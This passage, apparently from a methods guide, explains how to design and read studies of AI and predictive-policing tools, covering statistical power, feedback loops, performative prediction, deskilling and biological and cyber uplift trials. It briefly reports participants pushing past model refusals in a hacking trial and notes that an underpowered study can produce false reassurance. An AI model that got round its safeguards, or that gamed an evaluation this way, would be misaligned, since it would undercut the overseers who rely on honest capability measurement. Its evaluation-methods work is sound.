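The same arithmetic explains why the Philadelphia trial had so little chance of success. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) reanalysed the original three cells without their neighbours. Control districts had a property crime in these cells on 3.3% of days, compared with 1.3% in the marked-car districts. This 60% reduction amounts to only about 15 days against 6, across five districts and 90 days.

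They then calculated the power to detect a reduction of that size, using a standard formula and a simulation based on the trial's own data.

| Design | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 23 districts in each group | 32% | 63% |
| Predicted areas 15 times larger | 85% | Over 99% |

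Doubling the length of the trial would have achieved almost nothing, because it would have added no districts. The formula results are consistent with a ρ of about 0.14. At that value, 90 days in each of five districts are worth about 33 independent days in total. Running the trial for 180 days raises this to 35, and no trial length would raise it above 36. An AI study with two offices has the same problem, no matter how many months of data it collects.

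Much larger areas would help because more crime happens in them. The calculation assumes that crime rises in proportion to area and that one car still prevents 60% of it. The second assumption is hard to believe when the car has 15 times as much ground to cover, but according to the simulation, even a 12% reduction would be detectable in areas that large. Taylor and Ratcliffe also warn that larger areas put more residents under police scrutiny.

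One weakness of these calculations is that they use the 60% observed in the trial. Small trials often produce large effects by luck, and a study planned around such an effect will be too small. It's better to plan around the smallest effect that would change a decision.

### How to rule out a harmful effect

A study with 40 novices per group would miss a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% nearly nine times out of ten. A developer who treats "not significant" as "safe" could therefore get a reassuring result most easily by running a small study.

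The fix is to decide in advance how much uplift would be unacceptable, an amount called the *margin*. The study rules out a harmful effect only if the upper end of its interval is below the margin. The table shows four invented studies with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| People per group | Success without AI | Success with AI | 95% interval for uplift | Significant? | Rules out 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
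| 40 | 5% | 7.5% | −8 to +13 | No | No |
| 200 | 5% | 12% | +2 to +12 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 5% | 6% | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 5% | 7% | +0.5 to +3.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first and third studies both found "no significant uplift", but only the third is reassuring. The fourth found that the AI definitely helps, though by less than the researchers had said would matter. Philadelphia resembles the first study, while Bogotá is closer to the third, at least for total crime.

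The margin, meaning the uplift the study aims to rule out, should depend on the decision the study will inform. If 1,000 people a year might attempt something harmful, a 5-percentage-point uplift means 50 more successes a year. That might be tolerable for petty fraud, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands. Smaller margins require more participants. If the AI has no effect and 5% of people succeed without it, a study needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift, and about 1,900 per group for 2 points.

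Researchers should publish the margin before they collect data. They should also keep contamination low, because it shifts the whole interval towards zero.

### The case for description instead of power

Some researchers think this whole approach is wrong for laboratory studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

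On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A laboratory test confirmed the proinsulin for three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

There were far too few participants to tell whether the AI helped. If it made no difference, and the four people who finished on the first attempt would have finished in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone.

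Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study lacked statistical power, but they argue that aiming for power "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They also think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather observe people closely, record every mistake at every step, and learn how the AI changes what people do.

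In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some users said its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that models could refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment, an idea they would not have got from a success rate alone.

Their argument against statistical power is less convincing. Variation between people is why studies need random assignment and large groups, so it can't be a reason to do without them. Their rule of thumb for sample size is to divide 1 by the probability that a malicious user would give up on the AI after a failure. For a very determined person with a 1% chance of giving up, this gives 100 people. But the chance of giving up has no obvious connection to the chance of succeeding. If 1% of people with the AI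 would succeed, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

A small descriptive study can show that something is possible and where people get stuck, and it can help researchers improve the task before a bigger trial. It can't quantify uplift or rule it out. A large trial can do both, but if it records only success and failure, it won't show why the AI helped or whether a better interface would change the result. Observers can take notes in a large trial too, so researchers don't have to choose between the two approaches. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to identify where uplift occurs and build cheaper tests from the results.

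### Getting more from each participant

A study that can't recruit 430 people per group can gain precision in other ways, such as giving each person several tasks. Ten tasks from one person provide less information than one task from each of ten people, for the same reason that extra days in Philadelphia added so little. If ρ is 0.4 for tasks by the same person, ten tasks provide about as much information as one task from each of two people.

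If each person uses the AI on a random five of the ten tasks, each participant, strong or weak, counts equally towards both conditions. With the same ρ, and an AI that helps everyone about equally, this design needs roughly an eighth as many people as one that assigns each person to a single condition. However, people may learn from the AI and apply the lesson to tasks without it. This matters little for routine translations but a lot for a three-day laboratory procedure that people are doing for the first time.

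Another option is to test everyone's skills before assignment and adjust the results for their scores. If the scores correlate at r with the final results, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half. Grouping similar units before randomising, as Philadelphia did, works similarly but doesn't always help much. In Taylor and Ratcliffe's simulations, it raised statistical power only from 24% to 25%.

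Scoring partial progress can help even more when few people finish. In the Los Alamos pilot, the AI group passed 11 of a possible 15 days on the first attempt and the control group passed 6, which is more informative than comparing three finishers with one. The researchers recommend splitting a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still try the second. Suppose progress scores follow a bell curve and the AI shifts everyone's score up by the same amount. If that shift raises the share who finish from 5% to 10%, a study of the scores needs about 120 people per group, compared with 430 for a study that only counts finishers.

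A progress score is only a proxy for completing the task. An AI might help everyone through the easy early steps but not the hard one near the end, which would raise average progress without increasing the number of people who finish. Researchers should therefore choose the steps and their weights before the study, and report how many people completed each step.

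## When the tool changes the data used to judge it

A bigger sample doesn't help if an AI tool changes the records that researchers use to judge it. Predictive policing is the standard example. Officers patrol where the records show crime and write down what they find, and the new entries help decide where they patrol next. This loop is a *feedback effect*.

Suppose two areas, East and West, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in East and 10 in West. Each day, a single patrol goes to the area with the higher count and finds one incident.

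| Day | Recorded in East | Recorded in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |

The patrol never visits West, so nobody finds out that West has just as much crime. The forecasts match the police records on all 100 days. But they would also have matched every day if West had started with the extra incident, because the patrol would then have gone only to West.

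### An urn full of crime reports

Real patrols don't always go to the place with the highest count. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that includes chance. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in East and a black ball for each in West. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

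If the two areas have equal crime, East's share of the patrols settles at a random level. When the urn starts with 11 red balls and 10 black, that share ends up between 32% and 73% in about 95% of runs, although the right answer is 50%. Even a slight difference in crime makes the result more extreme. If patrols find crime on 11% of visits to one area and 10% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the first area.

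The researchers correct for this by throwing away some of the incidents that police found only because the model sent them there. For example, patrols might go to East 90% of the time and find an incident on half of their visits to each area.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents found | 45 | 5 |
| Share of incidents kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents added to the model | 4.5 | 4.5 |

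The model now learns that the areas are equal. Weighting each incident by 1 divided by the chance that a patrol was there would have the same effect, but only if every area has some chance of a visit. When the patrol always goes to the area with the higher count, West's chance is zero, and no weighting can recover crimes that nobody looked for. For the weighting to work, the police would have to send a few patrols to places chosen at random.

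The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in East, the model will still overestimate crime there.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known evidence for this loop is a simulation. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly.

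They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug crime records. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This result involves no feedback, because the algorithm is only reproducing a pattern already in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% in the places the algorithm targeted, and fed the new records back into it. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places then grew over the year.

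The 20% was an assumption, and no officers followed these maps. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, which could work in the opposite direction. If a patrol car prevents crimes in a targeted area, the count there falls and the algorithm targets other areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, lists the same omission among its limitations.

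PredPol mainly replied that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests to make predictions. The makers of HunchLab, the software in the Philadelphia trial, likewise said their crime data came from victims. This is a strong objection to the feedback loop argument, because a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. According to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%.

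The urn model gives some idea of how much this matters. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, Ensign and colleagues calculate that the busier one should get 56.7% of the patrols. If the model learns only from incidents that police find, it ends up with 100%. If incidents reported by the public get equal weight, their formula gives about 60%. With police finding only 6% of incidents, it would be within half a percentage point of the right answer. (Their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm were much noisier, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback with public reports included.)

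Lum answered the objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest, and she argues that any police records will be biased if some neighbourhoods report more of their crime than others. That's true, but uneven reporting is a different problem from the feedback loop. By itself, it produces an error that stays about the same size, while the loop can make the error grow.

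### When the public does the reporting

An error can be large even if its size stays constant. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They then trained an algorithm similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes.

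The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims and the lowest reporting rate. The algorithm predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it predicted 126% of the true number. An area in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as an area in Kennedy to become a hot spot. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate mostly corrected the number of hot spots per district, but the adjusted hot spots were often on the wrong streets.

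Patrols might also change how much crime people report, which is a problem for trials. Say an area has 100 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. New patrols prevent 10 burglaries, and residents come to trust the police more, so they report 60% of the remaining 90. Recorded burglaries rise from 50 to 54, and a successful programme looks like a failure. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, counts crimes and reports separately for this reason.

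The remedy is to measure the outcome independently of the tool. A household survey about burglary would work here, though surveying enough people in each small area is expensive. A cheaper option is to choose crimes whose recording depends less on police presence, as *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) did for a field experiment in Pittsburgh. Akpinar and colleagues note that officers made only four arrests during the experiment's 20,000 patrols, so arrests can't have affected the data much.

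### Did the algorithm change who was arrested?

The Los Angeles trial allows a more direct test, because a random draw decided each day whether officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested (p = 0.70). Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third.

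Inside the boxes on the map, though, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's boxes containing more crime, so they divided arrests by recorded crimes.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| North Hollywood | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Southwest | 10.7 | 10.3 |

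Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant, and it favoured the algorithm. This is useful evidence that switching from an analyst to this algorithm didn't greatly change who was arrested. (Two of the authors, as mentioned earlier, co-founded PredPol.)

But the trial can't detect a bias that the analyst and the algorithm share. If both maps sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods, the arrest shares would be identical and equally unfair. The Markup (2021) reported that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. An analyst working from the same crime reports might have chosen the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the arrests themselves were biased. Dividing arrests by recorded crime doesn't solve this, because the records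 may have the same bias. The study also has no data on people whom officers stopped or searched but didn't arrest.

The trial was even less suited to finding a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from the previous year of crime reports, including those from days when officers followed the analyst's map, and the analysts could see the crimes from algorithm days. Any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both maps, so comparing one day with the next would have missed it. To detect a loop, researchers would need to randomise whole districts and have each district's algorithm learn only from its own records. This would leave far fewer units to compare and bring all the problems that the Philadelphia trial had.

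### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it less likely to come true, as when police patrol an area because of a crime forecast and prevent the crime.

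Here is an invented version with numbers. A bank's customers would default 10% of the time at its normal interest rate. Every percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to charge enough extra interest to add half a point of real risk:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Each year the bank retrains its model on the previous year's defaults.

| Year | Predicted | Actual |
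|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20% the predictions are perfectly accurate and retraining no longer changes them. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*. It is not a good outcome, since half of the defaults wouldn't have happened without the model. Accuracy would be a misleading way to judge the model, because both its accuracy and the harm it did were lowest in the first year and highest at the end.

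Now suppose researchers freeze the model at its first version and randomly assign customers to the model or to the normal interest rate for a year. They would find 5 percentage points of extra defaults. That is the correct effect of the first version, but only half of what the bank will eventually see if it keeps retraining. Running the trial for ten years with the frozen model would give the same 5 points.

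Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes and some technical conditions hold. In the example, if each point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, the predictions would keep climbing. Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. But burglars, for example, may need months to notice a new patrol pattern, so a short trial can miss slow feedback even when nobody retrains the algorithm.

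### Does using AI change people's skills?

AI assistance can also change what people can do without it. Programmers may get worse at programming if they stop practising, or better if they read the AI's explanations. Either change makes it harder to measure how they would have performed if they had never used the AI. Here is an invented example, using a company's success rates on a standard task.

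| Group | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 60% | 65% |
| Had the AI all year, tested with it | 80% | 82% |
| Had the AI all year, tested without it | 60% | 50% |

If the company gives everyone the AI and then switches it off for a random half of the staff after a year, it will measure an uplift of 32 points (82 − 50). The random assignment is fine, but the control group has spent a year relying on the AI. Compared with people who never had it, the gain is 17 points (82 − 65). The other 15 points come from staff getting worse at working without the AI, which makes it appear to have become much more valuable. To find this out, the company has to keep a group without the AI for the whole year.

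Randomised studies have found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence, including trials by Bastani and colleagues, by Barcaui, and by Contractor and Reyes. The table lists these trials with two more recent studies, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). Every result is from a test taken without AI.

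| Study | Participants | Result compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school students across the trial | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain left after a week |
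| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | 50% against 67% on a quiz |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 people online | 71% against 77% of problems solved |

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI could ask it for complete, correct code. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, according to the technology news site InfoQ (2026), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the study had measured only speed, it would have missed its main result.

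The Liu researchers made this mistake in their first experiment and corrected it in their second. Participants solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers, and then everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these final problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by asking for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone got the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 12.

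How people use the AI probably matters, but most of the evidence is weak because people choose how to use it. In the second Liu experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Not using the AI wouldn't have improved their skills, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Bastani and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they randomly assigned students to the chatbot that gave hints.

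None of this establishes that AI causes lasting loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about several of these experiments, and argues that immediate performance, performance on new problems and change over time need separate comparisons. Many of the tests came minutes after people lost the AI, so some may have done worse because they were annoyed rather than because they had lost skill. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removing it at the same moment the other group lost the AI.

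Researchers should therefore test both groups without AI on new tasks at the end of the study, and again weeks or months later, because an immediate test alone can understate the gap between them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 24% of students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their own code straight after the session, and 41% couldn't at the later test. Among students without AI, the figure was 4% both times. The study had only 55 students, though, and remembering a line of code is very different from being able to program.

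### When an AI marks the work

Measuring quality with an AI creates another loop. Fan cites a report in which nearly half of educators' conversations with an AI about assessment handed it the grading. Researchers are tempted to do the same, since an AI can mark thousands of essays overnight. The trouble comes if it is more generous to writing that resembles its own:

measured effect = true effect + (marking error in AI group − marking error in control group)

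A marker distorts the measured effect only if it is more generous to one group than the other, because equal errors cancel. Suppose an AI marker gives the AI group an average of 78 and the control group 70, while experienced human markers who don't know which group wrote which essay give the same essays averages of 72 and 69. The effect is 8 points by the AI marks but 3 by the human marks.

Human markers may also be too impressed by fluent writing, so it is better to use an outcome that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether a program works or a customer complains again. If that isn't possible, researchers can have people blindly re-mark a random sample from each group and use the difference between the human and AI marks to correct the AI's.

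The outcome also has to be something participants can't use their own AI to change. Fan describes data from an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT came out, students' performance rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The study wasn't randomised, but someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

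### Retraining and opponents who adapt

Feedback can also reach the AI when its developer trains it on what users do. Lum and Isaac give two older examples. Users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, which became part of its training data, and Microsoft suspended its account within a day. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had started offering flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu.

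A coding assistant could have the same problem if its developer retrains it on code that users accepted. Users accept some suggestions because they are good and others because they are tired. The next version learns from both, and a rising acceptance rate would look like improvement even if the suggestions were no better. The urn correction suggests that the developer could randomly withhold suggestions in, say, 5% of cases, record which ones, and use the code people write there as a check on what they do without the AI. This wouldn't remove the effects of having used the assistant on other days, so it can't replace a comparison group that never gets the assistant.

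Researchers can freeze the model during the study to get a clear answer about one version, then repeat the study with later versions. Each repeat needs a new random assignment and the same independently measured outcome. Otherwise, a change in the results could come from the new model, more experienced users or different marking.

Repeated waves of measurement matter most when someone is trying to defeat the tool. Perdomo and colleagues treat people adapting to a decision rule to gain an advantage as a special case of performative prediction. For example, an AI that helps bank staff spot fraud might catch 80% of attempts in its first month but only 50% by the sixth, because fraudsters have learned what it looks for. A one-month trial would overstate its long-term value. The roles are reversed in a study of AI-assisted attacks, where real defenders would change their systems after the first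 few break-ins but the study's defences stay the same.

If researchers randomise which payments the AI checks, fraudsters can't tell which ones those are, so they change their methods for all payments. The control group's results then change too, and the comparison wouldn't measure the AI's effect properly. Randomising separate banks or regions would be better, provided that the same fraudsters don't work in all of them. Researchers could also pay a team to attack the system, give the team several weeks to learn from its failures, and report each week's results.

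A company can limit the cost of keeping a group without the AI for this long by making that group smaller than half of the staff. In a company of 1,000 people, withholding the tool from 100 makes the confidence interval about two-thirds wider than an even split would, but lets the other 900 use it. Contamination is harder to prevent over a year, so the company should keep measuring how much those 100 people use other AI.

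## Running and reading a dangerous-capability study

A dangerous-capability study estimates how much an AI system would help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Because researchers can't recruit real attackers or let anyone carry out a real attack, they test volunteers on a safer task. The result can be accurate for those volunteers on that task and still be a poor guide to the real threat.

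The first trials found little evidence that AI access helped. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 slightly improved answers about creating a biological threat, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. In a RAND study from the same year, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a summer 2023 AI model and some without one, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability.

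Four more trials came out in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial that RAND ran for AISI.

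### Choosing the stand-ins

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the attacker | Novices, mostly students | Novices, most with a technical background | People with a little relevant training | Novices and more technical people |
| Stand-in for the attack | Laboratory tasks | Test questions and coding tasks | Written plans | Simulated break-ins |
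| Time allowed | 156 hours | Up to 13 hours per task | One or two days | Eight hours |
| AI safeguards | Off | On | Pre-release model | On |
| What counted as success | Samples that met a set standard | Correct answers | Experts' ratings | Completed break-ins |

Researchers first choose the *threat actor*, the kind of person they are worried about. Gupta and colleagues chose someone with a little training. Participants could write a biological plan only if they had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The results therefore don't apply to complete beginners or to trained biologists.

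The stand-in task can be easier or harder than the real one. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but they also banned participants from asking anyone for help, as an attacker could. Written plans are further from reality, since nobody tests whether they would work. Several specialists whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were very doubtful about using such plans as a stand-in.

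*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and in an uplift study the participants have to do it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in AI use before assigning the groups, so the training can't explain any difference between them. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the AI, although that is an obvious thing to try when an experiment looks wrong. A determined attacker with months to practise might get much more from the same model.

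The models also changed during the laboratory trial. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is for a mixture of models.

Testing with safeguards on shows what the released product does, at least until someone finds a way past them. In the hacking trial, half of the AI group met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up attempts. A low score with safeguards on could therefore reflect either refusals or a lack of capability. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to test it with them off, which shows what the model could do for someone who gets around them.

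The people who score the results shouldn't know which participants had AI. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different groups together before anyone assessed them. Blinding is harder with written work. Gupta and colleagues hid the group labels from their experts, but AI can leave traces in the writing. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, so an expert could sometimes guess who had it.

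### Nine successes in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave both groups internet access, but blocked AI for one and gave the other the leading mid-2025 models. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from scratch. The virus in the study can't replicate by itself. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task.

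| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The last row is the headline result, and it depends on nine people who succeeded, five without AI and four with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

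The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79. To get an interval for a ratio, we work with its logarithm, which has a standard error of about

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Multiplying this by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 3.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.79 ÷ 3.6 to 0.79 × 3.6, or about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small counts and get 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with the AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

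The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results look better for AI on the intermediate steps, where the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead on every step. A statistical model that allows for this estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

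Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks into one analysis. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. The good result for cell culture also raises the estimates for harder tasks, which would be misleading if AI helps mainly with the easier ones.

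They conclude that the uplift is probably modest. That is probably right, but a 2.35-fold uplift, the upper end of the range, would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 15%, which would not be modest if the task involved a real weapon.

The paper reports the cell culture result as an improvement, but the difference in success rates (69% against 55%) narrowly misses statistical significance. It becomes significant only when the analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and excluding people after assignment can bias the comparison. The firmer evidence is that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

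The participants' own opinions would have been a poor guide to the effect of AI. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Four times as accurate, in a sense

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, while novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure in the same words. But 4.16 is the ratio of the two groups' *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

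The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when the starting rate is higher. If novices got half of the questions right without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean they got 81% right with it, or 1.6 times as many. Readers who see only "4.16 times" can't tell how much accuracy improved.

The increase is still large. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41% and novices without it scored 10%, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so it's important to check whether the novices had more time than that before concluding that they outperformed virologists.

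The study is smaller than it looks because only ten people took the written tests. They switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next in a fixed order. Each person answered many questions, but as earlier sections explained, these answers provide less information than the same number from different people. The other 47 participants did the coding and longer problem-solving tasks, usually one each.

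AI made no clear difference on one of those longer tasks, where the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on. If they're right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from helping people find information. But this result is weak evidence either way, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

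On most tests, the best AI model working alone did better than novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were discarding correct answers, so 25% understates what someone could score by copying the model's reply. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, although a few participants had found some of that test's questions online.

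The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but according to the main text, 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention a refusal may have met one without recording it, or may have asked for nothing that a model would refuse.

### Why the two results differ

Chance could explain part of the gap between the laboratory and computer-based results, but probably not all of it. The laboratory counts give an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0. The interval in the computer-based study runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart.

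Different base rates don't explain it either, since the success rate without AI was around 5–7% in both studies. The low rate was a much bigger problem in the laboratory study, where each person contributed only one result on the main outcome.

Physical skill is the most natural explanation, but the need for it shrinks the uplift only if the people who have it would mostly have worked out what to do without AI. Suppose instead that one in ten of the novices who know what to do can carry it out, with or without AI. If AI triples the number who know, the number who finish also triples. Here is an invented example with 100 novices, ten of whom have the practical skill.

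| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Know what to do | 20 | 60 |
| Know what to do and have the skill | 8 | 10 |

A written test would find that AI triples performance, a laboratory trial would find that it raises performance by a quarter, and both would be correct. The difference matters to a developer because the 40 people who still fail in the laboratory now know what to do, and some of them could learn the skill or hire someone who has it.

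A long study could also hide an effect. If AI saves people six days, it makes a big difference in a one-week study and a much smaller one in an eight-week study, because the control group has time to catch up. Scoring also matters, because a test question only requires the right answer, and a model can supply all of it. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task, and the AI group requested the correct ones about as often as the control group did.

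A result from AISI fits this pattern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, a task that depends mostly on knowledge. The article also reports that novices in AISI's studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. That is worrying, but five novices in Hong and colleagues' control group also succeeded without AI, so successes alone don't measure uplift.

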